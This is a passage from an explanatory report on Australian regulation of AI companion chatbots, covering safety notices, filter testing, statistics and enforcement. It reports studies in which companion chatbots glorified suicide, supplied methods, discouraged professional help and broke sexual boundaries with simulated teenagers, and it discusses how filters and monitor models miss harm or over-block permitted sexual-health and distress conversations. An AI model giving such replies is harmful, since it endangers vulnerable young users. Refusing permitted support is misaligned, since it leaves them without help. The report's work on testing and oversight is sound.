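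### Staff, testing and training

Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. eSafety considered even this number limited for the size of the service. Chai reported 6.5 safety staff, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Nomi had seven employees in total and said they shared the safety work. A company that small would struggle to run a moderation department, though its users may be as vulnerable as Character.AI's.

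All four companies reported red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Character.AI and Chai said they tested every model in use, while Nomi and Chub AI tested only some. Nomi said it held back models that failed its self-harm tests. Chub AI made no changes as a result of its testing during the quarter.

Every company except Chub AI also used its users' conversations to train its models further. If many users steer their characters towards sex, training on those conversations can make the next version more sexual with everyone, including children, unless the company removes the sexual material first. Character.AI and Chai said they filtered the conversations for child abuse, self-harm and pornography. Nomi mentioned filtering only for child abuse and self-harm.

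### Unverified answers and missing error rates

The companies' answers are self-reported and cover one quarter. eSafety did no technical tests or independent research to check them. The unflattering answers are the most credible, because a company has little reason to claim falsely that it employs no safety staff. Character.AI's statement that it filtered every relevant model deserves more caution.

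Even if all the companies' answers are true, they do not show that the filters work. eSafety asked for the error rate of each tool. Chub AI had no error rates, and Nomi had once recorded some but no longer did. Chai rated its tools as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said it measured performance in other ways. eSafety did not comment in its summary on how effective any of the tools were.

The percentages are also easy to misread because they are shares of models, not conversations. Nomi's figures are all close to multiples of one-sixth, which would fit a total of six models. Suppose one of the six handled 90% of all messages and the other five handled 2% each. A filter on those five would cover 83% of the models but only 10% of the messages. This is a concern in Nomi's case because the models without prompt filters for self-harm and pornography included the only one Nomi had developed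 itself.

Nomi's figures on outputs are also unreliable because eSafety reports them inconsistently. In the text of its findings, eSafety says that Nomi did not check for self-harm on 17% of its models, but the description of the accompanying chart gives 17% as the share that Nomi did check and 83% as the share it did not. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way.

User complaints do not measure how often the chatbots produced harmful replies. During the quarter, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports worldwide about pornography, 1,527 about child abuse material and 642 about self-harm, while Nomi confirmed four reports of any kind. Character.AI has many more users and a clear ban on pornography, so it would receive more complaints even if its chatbot produced harmful replies less often. On a social network, a stranger can report a harmful post, but usually only the user who prompted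 a companion's reply sees it, and a teenager enjoying an explicit role-play is unlikely to report it.

Estimating how often children receive harmful replies would require a sample of real conversations or independent tests with realistic prompts. In a statement marking ten years in the role, the Commissioner similarly argued that company policies and assurances cannot show whether safeguards work, and that regulators need the power to examine AI systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

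### What the companies changed, and why

Chub AI's withdrawal is the change most clearly linked to eSafety. The company blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was discussing the Expectations with it. eSafety lists this among the changes made since the companies received their notices, but Chub AI left 15 days before its formal notice, which eSafety sent anyway because the company could have returned. Three weeks before the withdrawal, eSafety had registered the code that would have required Chub AI to check ages or filter its outputs, so the code may also have been a reason for leaving. A user with a VPN could presumably still reach the site, as Chub AI's own message had suggested.

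Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for those under 18. These are the most important changes for children, and the hardest to attribute to a single cause. When eSafety met the company in September 2025, Character.AI already faced two American lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven chatbot companies. That autumn, California passed rules on companion chatbots and New York's took effect. The Australian codes were due the following March. The financial risk from an Australian notice was modest by comparison. The notice may have added to the pressure, but there is no good reason to think it was decisive.

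Some of Character.AI's other safeguards predate the notice, so they cannot be a result of it. By September 2025 the company had self-harm pop-ups, reminders that characters are not real, an alert after an hour's use and activity reports for parents. Insurance Journal reports that the company pointed to the pop-ups when it responded to one of the American lawsuits. Character.AI has since told eSafety that it is developing a system to detect negative emotional cues.

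Chai told eSafety that, as of 8 March 2026, it no longer offered free access in Australia. The codes took effect the next day. The timing and the restriction to one country strongly suggest an Australian cause, more likely the codes than a notice sent five months earlier. People can still download the app but must pay for a subscription to chat. This is a barrier for many children, though not for those who can use a parent's app store account. Chai also improved its reporting system and began redirecting some harmful prompts as users typed them.

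Nomi changed the least. After the reporting period, it added a hidden instruction for every character to reject child abuse material and the encouragement of self-harm. Such an instruction is quick and easy to add, but a model may not always follow it. Nomi also promised "further age assurance functionality" without publishing a date. Its changes came after eSafety's questions and concerned the same subjects, so the notice may well have prompted them. British plans could also have influenced both Nomi and Chai. UTS notes that the British government announced in February 2026 that it would apply its rules on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

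### Later notices

eSafety's next non-periodic notices, in April 2026, went to the game companies behind Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam. They concerned grooming, radicalisation and bullying. In a briefing that month, eSafety said that it could send notices to more companies with AI products but did not name any. The earlier notice to X about terrorist material had included questions about its chatbot, Grok, but after X's challenge the tribunal sent the matter back to eSafety.

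The four companion companies have not had to report a second time under their notices. By contrast, in July 2024 eSafety ordered Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large technology companies to report on child sexual abuse every six months for two years. By the second round, Discord had begun checking videos for known abuse material and Microsoft had extended its checks on email attachments and stored files. *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse online* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that serious gaps remained in July 2026. Repeated reporting at least lets eSafety see which gaps a company has closed. A second report from Nomi could show whether the promised age checks exist and whether anyone now works on safety full-time.

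## Testing whether a chatbot's replies meet the rules

None of the four companion companies gave eSafety a numerical error rate for its filters, so outsiders do not know how often their chatbots give children the material that the codes restrict. Testers can estimate this by holding conversations with a chatbot and counting the bad replies. But showing that bad replies are rare takes a large number of conversations, and the result can soon go out of date.

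### Why a reply is harder to check than a post

A chatbot can refuse a message one day and give an explicit answer to the same message the next, so a tester learns little from sending it once. The replies vary because the chatbot writes each one anew. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one of the likelier words at random. A post on a social network, by contrast, is the same for everyone who sees it, so a moderator can read it, decide whether it breaks a rule and remove it, and software can find the copies.

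The reply also depends on the character's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the app has stored about the user. A test account starts with no history, so the replies it gets may be quite different from those sent to a 15-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for six months.

User-made characters greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Character.AI hosts more than 10 million of them, according to Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*. Each has its own description and personality, so testers who find no problems with a trip planner learn little or nothing about how a jealous boyfriend character will reply. A single 20-message conversation with each character would take more than 200 million messages.

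Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* that companion apps and their models also change "without public versioning". A tester who returns in July may not know that the company has replaced the chatbot tested in May. If an update doubled the share of conversations that go wrong, from 1% to 2%, a tester would need about 2,300 conversations before the update and another 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

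### The layers of protection and how each fails

A provider can start by rewarding the model during training for refusing dangerous requests and responding well to distress, which makes bad replies less likely but does not rule them out. A companion company may also train its model to be affectionate and agreeable, which can make bad replies more likely. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja (2026) tested Replika with nine invented users, including some with depression and eating disorders. Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity and care, yet they frequently mirrored or normalised self-harm and disordered eating.

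A cheaper option is for the provider to give the model written instructions that say the user is a teenager and list what to avoid. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with and without such an instruction. The instruction cut failures on romantic and sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Instructions seem to work best against behaviour they name, and the judgment needed to notice a hint is harder to convey in a sentence or two.

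A filter on the user's messages can stop a request before the model answers it, but it can't stop a harmful reply to an innocent message. eSafety's guidance treats such replies as a separate risk, which arises "inadvertently without explicit prompting".

An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. It can catch an explicit description, but a filter that checks one reply at a time lacks the context of the conversation. "Yes, I think you're ready" is harmless after a question about a driving test and dangerous after a message about suicide. Apps that display replies word by word must either hold the text back until the filter has checked all of it or remove words that the user has already read.

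A provider can also have a second model monitor the whole conversation. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) tested 20 language models in this role on 2,123 real Replika conversations collected from Reddit. Some of the models detected explicit harm effectively but had limited success with implicit harm. People choose what to post on Reddit, so these conversations are probably more dramatic than average, and a monitor on a live app would have to find rarer and less dramatic cases.

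Using several layers helps less when they miss the same dangerous exchanges. An input filter and an output filter that each miss 10% of these exchanges would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. But filters that both rely on explicit wording will tend to make the same mistakes, so together they could miss close to 10%.

### How many clean tests are enough?

If a tester holds *n* independent conversations and finds no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

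| Clean test conversations | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but the test cannot show that. One failure in 3,000 conversations would raise the limit to about 1,600 per million.

Wren, the invented companion app, has 60,000 monthly users in Australia. If each has 15 conversations a month, Wren handles 900,000. Even after 3,000 clean tests, about 900 of those could still fail every month, or one in a thousand. The company avoids the code's category for high-impact AI only if the likelihood of restricted material is "very low". It could argue that one in a thousand is very low, but eSafety could argue that 900 failures a month is too many to qualify.

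The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and typical of real ones, and neither is likely. Testers usually write a few dozen scenarios and run each many times, and runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. If 3,000 conversations came from 30 scenarios and every run of a scenario gave the same result, the tester would have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 10% instead of 0.1%. Most tests fall between these extremes, so testers usually learn more from new scenarios than from extra runs of old ones.

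Real conversations are also linked. The same teenager comes back each evening, the app carries details from one conversation to the next, and one bad update affects every user at once. If failures were independent, a teenager who had 300 conversations a year, each with a 0.1% chance of failure, would have a 26% chance of at least one bad conversation that year. In practice, failures probably cluster among users who talk about sex, self-harm or despair. Fewer children would then encounter a failure, but some would encounter failures repeatedly, and those children may be the least able to cope.

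A company and a critic could also accurately report different failure rates for the same chatbot, if one counts replies and the other counts conversations. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion characters, labels a conversation unsafe if any reply in it is unsafe. Under that rule, a chatbot that fails in 1% of its replies would fail in about 18% of conversations with 20 replies, again assuming that failures are independent.

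### Tests with simulated teenagers

Mock and colleagues ran the larger of two recent tests, for the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University. Twelve American clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. A language model then played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges each. Scenarios branched into versions in which the teenager revealed more or less, accepted or declined help, or accepted or challenged a limit the chatbot had set. Another model scored the replies against 22 safety criteria.

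| Failure rate | No added instruction | Told that the user is a teenager |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The overall failure rates are higher than the rate a teenager would encounter in one conversation, because a chatbot was counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any of about nine versions of a scenario. Mock and colleagues found that, without the instruction, the failure rate was 19.9% in conversations where the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% in those where the teenager declined it.

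With the instruction, the models' failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Without it, the failure rate on help with substance misuse rose by 11.9 percentage points when a teenager challenged a limit. A test that stops after the first refusal would miss this increase. Mock and colleagues compare seven youth safety tests, including their own, and only three of them score whole conversations.

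Mock and colleagues accessed the models through developer interfaces, so their conversations did not include a companion app's character, memory or filters. A model playing a romantic character could easily do worse than 5% on sexual boundaries.

Liao and colleagues, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested live products. They held 960 conversations of 20 turns with Character.AI, Replika and four general chatbots. A language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, first with suicidal thoughts and then with a plan. Another model flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour by the chatbots, such as giving methods, glorifying suicide and discouraging professional care.

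| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Companion apps gave crisis referrals in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for general chatbots. When the teenage personas had suicidal thoughts but no plan, companion apps averaged 10.6 flags for harmful content per conversation and general chatbots averaged 4.2.

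The referral figure is surprising because Character.AI told eSafety that it shows a pop-up when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. The word list may have missed such mentions in the personas' mix of English, Singlish and other languages. The pop-up may also have appeared outside the chat, which would have kept it out of the transcript. A regulator would need to record the screen as well as the text to check whether it appeared.

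Many of these failures would not breach the Australian codes, which do not require a chatbot to notice distress or refer anyone to help. Another of Liao and colleagues' results most closely matches the codes' definition of self-harm material. In 170 of the 240 companion conversations with a suicide plan (71%), the chatbot glorified or normalised suicide, pushed the user towards acting or supplied harmful methods. Some of those replies may not meet the legal definition, but the rate is far too high for a provider to call the risk immaterial.

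These results do not show what Australian teenagers now get from Character.AI, which has removed open-ended chat for its under-18 users in Australia. An app may also apply stricter settings to a teenager's account than it does when a tester adopts a teenage persona. The results do not provide a rate for sexual content because all the scenarios were about suicide.

Both teams found that chatbots often recognise a danger and still respond badly. Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but had one of the highest rates of harm. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some chatbots write out before they reply. Replies failed in 66% of cases where the reasoning didn't mention the risk, 58% where it mentioned the risk but left out some of the steps the situation called for, and 14% where it included every step. Chatbots that deliberately skipped or postponed a step in their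 reasoning almost always did so because the teenager had refused help. A provider whose software detects distress therefore also needs to specify what the chatbot should do next.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Having people score 32,555 conversations would cost too much, so both teams used a language model. Mock and colleagues checked theirs against clinicians on 30 conversations. The model agreed with the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all. On 58 replies where one did apply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is good enough to rank chatbots whose scores are far apart, but the model's score for any single reply is weak evidence.

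Liao and colleagues asked six experts to review the definitions that the judge used. The review shows that the categories make sense, but not that the judge applied them correctly. Even if a judge wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless replies, a third of harmless 20-reply conversations would contain at least one false flag. Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one flag in 46.7% of its conversations, and some of those flags could be false. Five or more false flags in one conversation would be extremely rare at that error rate, so the figures in the table are more reliable.

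A company facing a penalty would first challenge the model used to judge its chatbot's replies. eSafety could have clinicians or classification experts read the conversations that the model flags as suspicious. They would also have to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag, to catch what it missed.

### Filters that block too much

Under the codes, a chatbot may explain contraception to a 15-year-old, or talk kindly with one who feels suicidal, because neither reply is restricted material. A crude filter cannot distinguish these conversations from forbidden ones, since they share much of their vocabulary. A provider can get a very low failure rate by blocking every mention of sex or suicide, but the codes do not require this, and it also blocks permitted replies.

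Even a fairly accurate filter would mostly block the wrong messages, because so few messages seek restricted material. If 1,000 in a million do, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 950 messages correctly and 9,990 by mistake. Questions about puberty, sexual health, abuse and despair would make up a large share of the mistakes because they look most like restricted material. Children often ask assistants personal questions, so the harm could be considerable.

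The two tests address this only indirectly. Mock and colleagues count missing support as a failure, so a chatbot that simply refused to talk to a suicidal teenager would score badly. Their results on suicide and self-harm suggest that unhelpful replies are common, but don't separate blocked replies from poor ones. Liao and colleagues class a conversation without harmful flags as safe, but warn that the user may not have received adequate support. Neither team reports how often chatbots refuse ordinary questions about sexual health, so a provider could improve its score on sexual boundaries by refusing to discuss sex at all.

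A fairer test would pair each forbidden request with a harmless one on the same subject and report the error rate for each type. The digital duty of care excludes some kinds of harmless material. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a report on the bill, discusses public health and harm-reduction material among them.

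### What the codes demand and what eSafety can check

The codes leave nearly all of these choices to the provider. Tier 2 providers that filter instead of checking ages must review and test their models "regularly", but the codes don't specify a sample size, pass mark or interval. Providers must publish an explanation of their safety measures but may keep their test results private.

Little in the rules deals with updates to a chatbot's model. eSafety's code for standalone services requires a new risk assessment when a provider changes its service in a way that would move it into a higher risk tier. If another company supplies the model and updates it, the provider could argue that it has not changed its own service, even though the update may alter every reply. eSafety can ask for a compliance report no more than once in 12 months, and an app may use several models in that time.

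eSafety's guidance does settle one question of method. Providers must judge whether a service can generate restricted material by assessing it "as it is provided to end-users". A clean result for the underlying model is therefore not enough if the app adds a seductive character to it.

eSafety can already do some testing itself. Its guidance lists "directly assessing features and functions on a service" as a form of monitoring, along with complaints, media reports and evidence from researchers. Once it opens an investigation, it can compel anyone to produce relevant documents or answer questions, which should include a company's internal test results.

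The regulator generally pursues systemic failures rather than isolated incidents. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) takes the same approach to the new duty. A failure rate measured across many conversations would therefore be much stronger evidence than one alarming reply.

The new law should make such measurements easier. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lets eSafety use "sock puppet identities", or invented accounts, to generate material, including with AI. It also protects people who use this power in good faith from civil claims, so a company could not sue them for breaking its terms of use. The bill still included sock puppets, along with schemes for access to data, when the Senate committee reported in November.

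The draft power covers only material that is not a crime to produce, so it does not authorise eSafety to test whether a chatbot will write child abuse material. Separate defences in the Criminal Code protect people who act in good faith solely to help eSafety with its work on illegal content, but a cautious official would want legal advice before relying on them. Age checks also make testing harder, because an adult official cannot easily pass a face scan as a 15-year-old. eSafety may need companies to provide test accounts with a teenager's settings.

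In November 2026, the Commissioner called for powers to examine AI systems, stronger technical capabilities and more visibility into the "underlying systems, processes and outcomes" of online services, Telecompaper reports. Her office has a budget of about $50 million, according to Women's Agenda's *‘Outragement’* (2026), while the five technology companies it was investigating over the social media minimum age were worth US$2.4 trillion.

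The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a yearly budget against market values. Money may not be the main obstacle to testing. The Singaporean test used 960 conversations and needed no cooperation from the companies, and a regulator of eSafety's size could afford to repeat it every few months. Skilled staff are harder to find, but the Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025 to monitor and test AI systems, could supply some of them.

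eSafety can use invented accounts to find out what a chatbot can say to a teenager, but not how often real teenagers receive such replies. To measure that, it would need a random sample of real conversations, which only the companies hold. Those conversations include some of the most private things that children write. A sample could be useful without names or account details, and reviewers could examine it on the company's own systems so that no copies leave. Even then, a teenager who confided in a companion would probably not expect an official to read the conversation.

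## How breaches are pursued and penalised

eSafety must direct a companion company to comply with the age-restricted code before a court can fine it, and the fine is for disobeying that direction. By early December 2026, eSafety had used this power twice against other generative AI services. It had announced no direction, court case or penalty under the codes against a companion or a general chatbot.

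### From a complaint to the Federal Court

Take the first version of Wren, the invented app that permits erotic role-play and asks users only to type a date of birth. Suppose that a father finds explicit messages on his 15-year-old's phone and complains to eSafety. Under the procedure in eSafety's guidance for companies, the case could go like this:

1. An official opens an account, sees that there is no real age check, and looks for other complaints about the app.
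2. eSafety asks the company to fix the problem. If the company doesn't, eSafety can open an investigation and compel it, or anyone else, to produce documents. Refusing can bring civil or criminal penalties.
3. The Commissioner or a delegate decides whether the company has broken the code.
4. eSafety gives the company a formal warning or a written direction to comply.
5. If the company disobeys the direction, eSafety can issue an infringement notice, or ask a court for an injunction or a civil penalty.

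The company can ask eSafety to reconsider a direction within 30 days, or ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review it within 28.

The tribunal can in some cases review even the informal request in the second step. In February 2026 the Full Federal Court upheld a finding that the tribunal could review an informal alert from eSafety to X about a user's post, according to eSafety's briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing. eSafety considers the ruling limited to unusual facts, but it now tells companies in such messages that they do not have to act.

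A company can also give an undertaking, a written promise that a court can enforce. Roblox made nine informal commitments to eSafety in June 2025 and reported by the end of the year that it had kept them. eSafety then tested the service and found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Roblox gave an enforceable undertaking in August 2026 (The Straits Times, *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox*, 2026). An official can check a promise about contact settings in an afternoon, but would need thousands of test conversations to check a promise that a chatbot will stop encouraging self-harm.

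### When a penalty becomes possible

If Wren installs a proper age check before the deadline in the direction it received, no court can penalise it under the code for the months in which children got in. Under a standard, a court can penalise a company for the original breach even if the company has since fixed the problem.

| | Age-restricted code | Standard on unlawful material |
|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | Available | Available |
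| Direction to comply | Needed before a penalty | Not available |
| What a court can penalise | Disobeying the direction | The breach itself |

eSafety took the direct route against Telegram in August 2026. After a year-long investigation it sued the company for allegedly breaking the standard for messaging services, as So (2026), in *eSafety takes Telegram to Federal Court over pro-terror material's presence*, reports. eSafety alleges, among other things, that terrorist material stayed up for as long as three weeks after Australians had reported it. Telegram denies the allegations and says it will contest them.

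The codes leave a lot to a provider's judgment, including its own risk tier, so a small company can break them by honest mistake. The extra step in the codes is reasonable in that case, because a direction identifies the measures the company has broken and gives it time to comply. But a company that knows about the extra step can also keep a weak age check, and the customers who would leave over a stronger one, until eSafety writes to it.

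The first direction under the age-restricted codes, dated 19 May 2026, went to the provider of a "nudify" service, which turns photos of real people into sexual images. The service had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, according to eSafety (2026), and its Argentina-based provider had not replied to earlier approaches. In the *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026), the Commissioner classed it as a Tier 1 generative AI service and found two breaches, because it let users both generate and view pornography without an appropriate age check. eSafety gave the company 14 days to comply, half the 28 days allowed for applying to the tribunal.

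eSafety issued a second direction on 16 June, for the same two breaches, with a deadline of 16 July. It withheld the provider's name both times. By early December it had announced no court case over either direction.

Both directions concerned a missing age check, which anyone can see by opening the site. A breach by a Tier 2 companion whose provider chose to filter would be much harder to prove, because a few bad replies would not be enough.

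A company can also dispute which rules apply to it. In August 2026 the Federal Court held that a platform cannot belong to two service categories at once, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026). The ruling may undercut eSafety's view that a social network with a chat function follows the messaging standard for unlawful material. It also gives a company that adds a social feed to its companion app more reason to dispute the app's category, because the company could challenge a direction made under the wrong code.

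### How the maximum penalty is calculated

Australian laws usually set fines in penalty units, so that the government can raise all of them together. The maximum for disobeying a direction is 30,000 units for an individual and five times as many for a company. A unit was worth A$330 from 7 November 2024, according to AFSA's *Penalty units*, a page from the federal insolvency agency. The familiar maximum for a company is therefore:

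30,000 × 5 × A$330 = A$49.5 million

The penalty unit rose to A$364 for offences committed on or after 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). The same calculation now gives a maximum of A$54.6 million, the figure So reports in the Telegram case. A company that disobeyed the May direction in June would face the old maximum, and one that missed the July deadline would face the new one. The maximum applies to each contravention, so a company that disobeyed two directions could in theory face twice as much.

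These are maximum penalties, and a judge sets the actual amount. Under the general federal law on civil penalties, the judge must consider the nature and extent of the breach, any loss or damage it caused, the circumstances, and any earlier findings of similar conduct. The penalty in X Corp's transparency case was close to the maximum, but that maximum was small for a company of X's size. A judge would be much less likely to impose a penalty close to A$54.6 million on a company as small as Nomi's.

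Australian revenue figures for companion companies are hard to find, but they can be roughly estimated. If 5% of Character.AI's 160,000 or so monthly Australian users paid A$15 a month, the company would earn about A$1.4 million a year in Australia, and the maximum penalty would equal 38 years of that revenue. On the same assumptions, Wren's 60,000 users would bring in A$540,000 a year, and the maximum penalty would equal about 100 years of revenue.

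A small foreign company has little to earn in Australia, so it can simply block Australian users instead of paying for age checks or fighting in court.

### Reaching companies overseas

The Online Safety Act applies to foreign companies that serve Australians, and eSafety sent both directions by email, but it still has to identify the right recipient. Telegram earlier argued that eSafety had sent a notice to the wrong company in its group, which shows how a provider can use a complicated corporate structure as a defence.

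Collecting a penalty is harder. An Australian judgment can be enforced against assets in Australia, but courts in other countries commonly refuse to collect a foreign government's penalties. A companion app's developer could have no office, staff or bank account in Australia, even if Apple and Google earn commission on the app there.

The Federal Court can order a service to stop operating in Australia, but only if eSafety shows that the service's continued operation is a significant risk to community safety and that the provider has broken a civil penalty provision at least twice in the past 12 months. Disobeying a direction counts towards this, but breaking a code does not. Wren would therefore have to disobey directions at least twice before the court could make an order, and a company that had done so might well ignore the order too.

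The threat of court action can still work on a company that is willing to leave Australia. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company over "nudify" services that people had used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The company ran two of the world's most-visited nudify websites. Because the warning was for breaking a standard, eSafety could have gone straight to court, but it did not need to. eSafety says its action in late 2025 led three services that had been used this way in schools to withdraw from Australia.

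The 2024 case of *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* tested whether eSafety could control what people see outside Australia. After a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in a Sydney church, eSafety ordered X to remove copies of the video. X hid the posts from users in Australia but left them available elsewhere, so Australians could still reach them with a VPN. eSafety obtained a temporary order requiring X to hide them worldwide, but in May Justice Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court refused to extend it. He concluded that eSafety would not succeed in showing that the "reasonable steps" required by the Act included hiding the posts from users everywhere. eSafety dropped the case the following month.

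This limit matters less for companions than for violent videos. A single copy of a video anywhere in the world can reach Australians. The codes require a companion company only to protect children in Australia, which it can do by checking or blocking Australian users. VPNs are a weakness in both cases. According to the federal communications department's brief in the same set of papers, eSafety will consider whether providers have taken reasonable steps against such workarounds.

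### Pressure through app stores, search engines and model hosts

When a provider does not respond, eSafety can turn to larger companies that help people find that provider. Its enforcement priorities for 2026 include "gatekeepers" such as app stores and search engines, partly because they give access to services that ignore the regulator's letters. The results it lists include the removal from app stores of apps that pair strangers for random video chats.

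eSafety can order an app store to stop offering an app, or a search engine to remove a link, if certain conditions are met. An order to a search engine covers only links to class 1 material, the more serious of the Act's two classes. Child abuse material generated by a companion would qualify. Ordinary erotic role-play is class 2, so a link to a companion that offered it to children without an age check would probably fall outside the power.

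The codes also bind app stores, so eSafety could press Apple or Google about a companion app with the wrong age rating even if its developer never replied. This would not work for a companion that runs only in a web browser.

eSafety has also put pressure on companies that host AI models. After it raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms in 2025 to require everyone who uploads a model to take steps against its misuse for child abuse or pro-terror material, according to an eSafety statement carried by Medianet (2025). Hugging Face must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, or face enforcement action itself. The change does not cover models made for legal erotic role-play, so it does little to keep teenagers away from adult AI companions.

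The digital duty of care now lets eSafety issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites designed or used mainly to make fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. This power is more direct, but it does not cover AI companions.

### Action against chatbots since March 2026

eSafety has made companion chatbots an enforcement priority, but its known work on them under the codes has been preparatory. It held a webinar for generative AI providers in February 2026 and emailed companies a reminder when the codes took effect on 9 March. In early May, eSafety's staff wrote that they were asking the most-used AI and companion services in Australia for their own risk ratings, which they called "the first stage of ensuring safety for children".

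eSafety held 57 meetings with companies and industry bodies between January and April. Six were with Meta, and two were with companion companies, Chai and Character.AI. Both companion-company meetings were about the transparency notices.

The best-known investigation of a general chatbot began in January 2026, before the age-restricted codes applied. eSafety started investigating Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after reports that people had used it to create child sexual exploitation material. The investigation relies on the rules for unlawful material. eSafety acknowledges that those rules do not cover the wider problem of sexual images of adults made without their consent, and that the age-restricted codes only keep children from seeing such images. The investigation was still open in May.

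*Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots*, published in October 2025 by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, described chatbots as the "primary target" of the new codes. It objected that evidence of their use and harms in Australia was limited. eSafety's later survey provided figures on use but could not show how often companions cause serious harm. The prediction about targets has not proved correct so far, since the first two directions concerned pornography generators.

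The codes' six-month grace period explains part of the delay. Until 9 September, it protected providers that had reasonable grounds for falling short and were working towards compliance. Nomi, which had promised better age checks, might have qualified, but the Argentina-based provider, which never answered, could not. The grace period has now expired, so it does not explain why eSafety has held back since September.

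Money could be one reason. eSafety made an operating loss of A$5.6 million in 2024–25, which it attributes partly to the legal costs of several high-profile cases. A test case against an AI companion would also have to establish what counts as an adequate filter under a code that Parliament has now voted to replace, and no Australian court has settled that question. eSafety may also be negotiating privately, as it does not usually publicise negotiations while they continue.

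Some companies have changed their services without being fined, so the lack of penalties does not prove that the codes have failed. About 90% of the pornography sites that Australians visited most in 2025 have introduced age checks, according to eSafety, which contacted 26 providers that had none. Pornhub's owner instead limited its free Australian site to non-explicit material. eSafety could confirm these changes by visiting the sites. Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for minors is similarly easy to check. No comparable figure exists for companions that rely on filters, because nobody has published tests of these companions on Australian teenagers' accounts since the codes began.

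### Does a withdrawal count as a success?

eSafety includes Chub AI's departure among the "positive developments" that followed its transparency notices. The departure certainly removed a risky service from easy reach, since Chub AI did not filter its outputs at all. Whether Australian children are safer depends on where its users went.

Three "nudify" services left Australia in late 2025, and some of their users may have moved to another service, which is a concern. When eSafety acted against the Argentina-based service in May 2026, it noted that the service's Australian traffic had risen sharply over the previous six months. eSafety does not link the increase to the departures, and the whole market may have been growing.

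A withdrawal reduces harm only if the share of users who move to another service, multiplied by the relative risk of that service, is less than one. Suppose a quarter of a companion's young users move to a rival that is three times as likely to harm each of them, and the rest stop using companions. Total harm falls to 0.25 × 3, or 75%, of its earlier level. If half move, it rises to 150%.

By this test, Chub AI's departure was a good outcome, because few rivals could be much less careful. Losing Character.AI would be riskier. It had more safety staff than the other three companies combined and was the only one that eSafety credited with referring users to help, so many of its users could end up on more dangerous services. A penalty large enough to drive out every established company would leave children with companies that have no address or legal department, and adults would also lose a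 lawful product.

The better outcome is for a service to return with safeguards. According to eSafety, the three "nudify" services have since relaunched under a new owner with mandatory age checks. These checks keep children from using the tools but don't stop adults from uploading photos of children.

eSafety already has some of the data it would need to tell a useful withdrawal from a harmful one. It began monitoring visits to popular AI chatbot sites and apps before the codes took effect, and it uses similar figures to look for children moving between social networks. It could compare traffic to the remaining companions before and after one leaves, and then test the ones that grew. Traffic figures would not reveal the ages of the people who moved, however, and would miss anyone using a VPN.

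## The duty of care and the rule on emotional dependence

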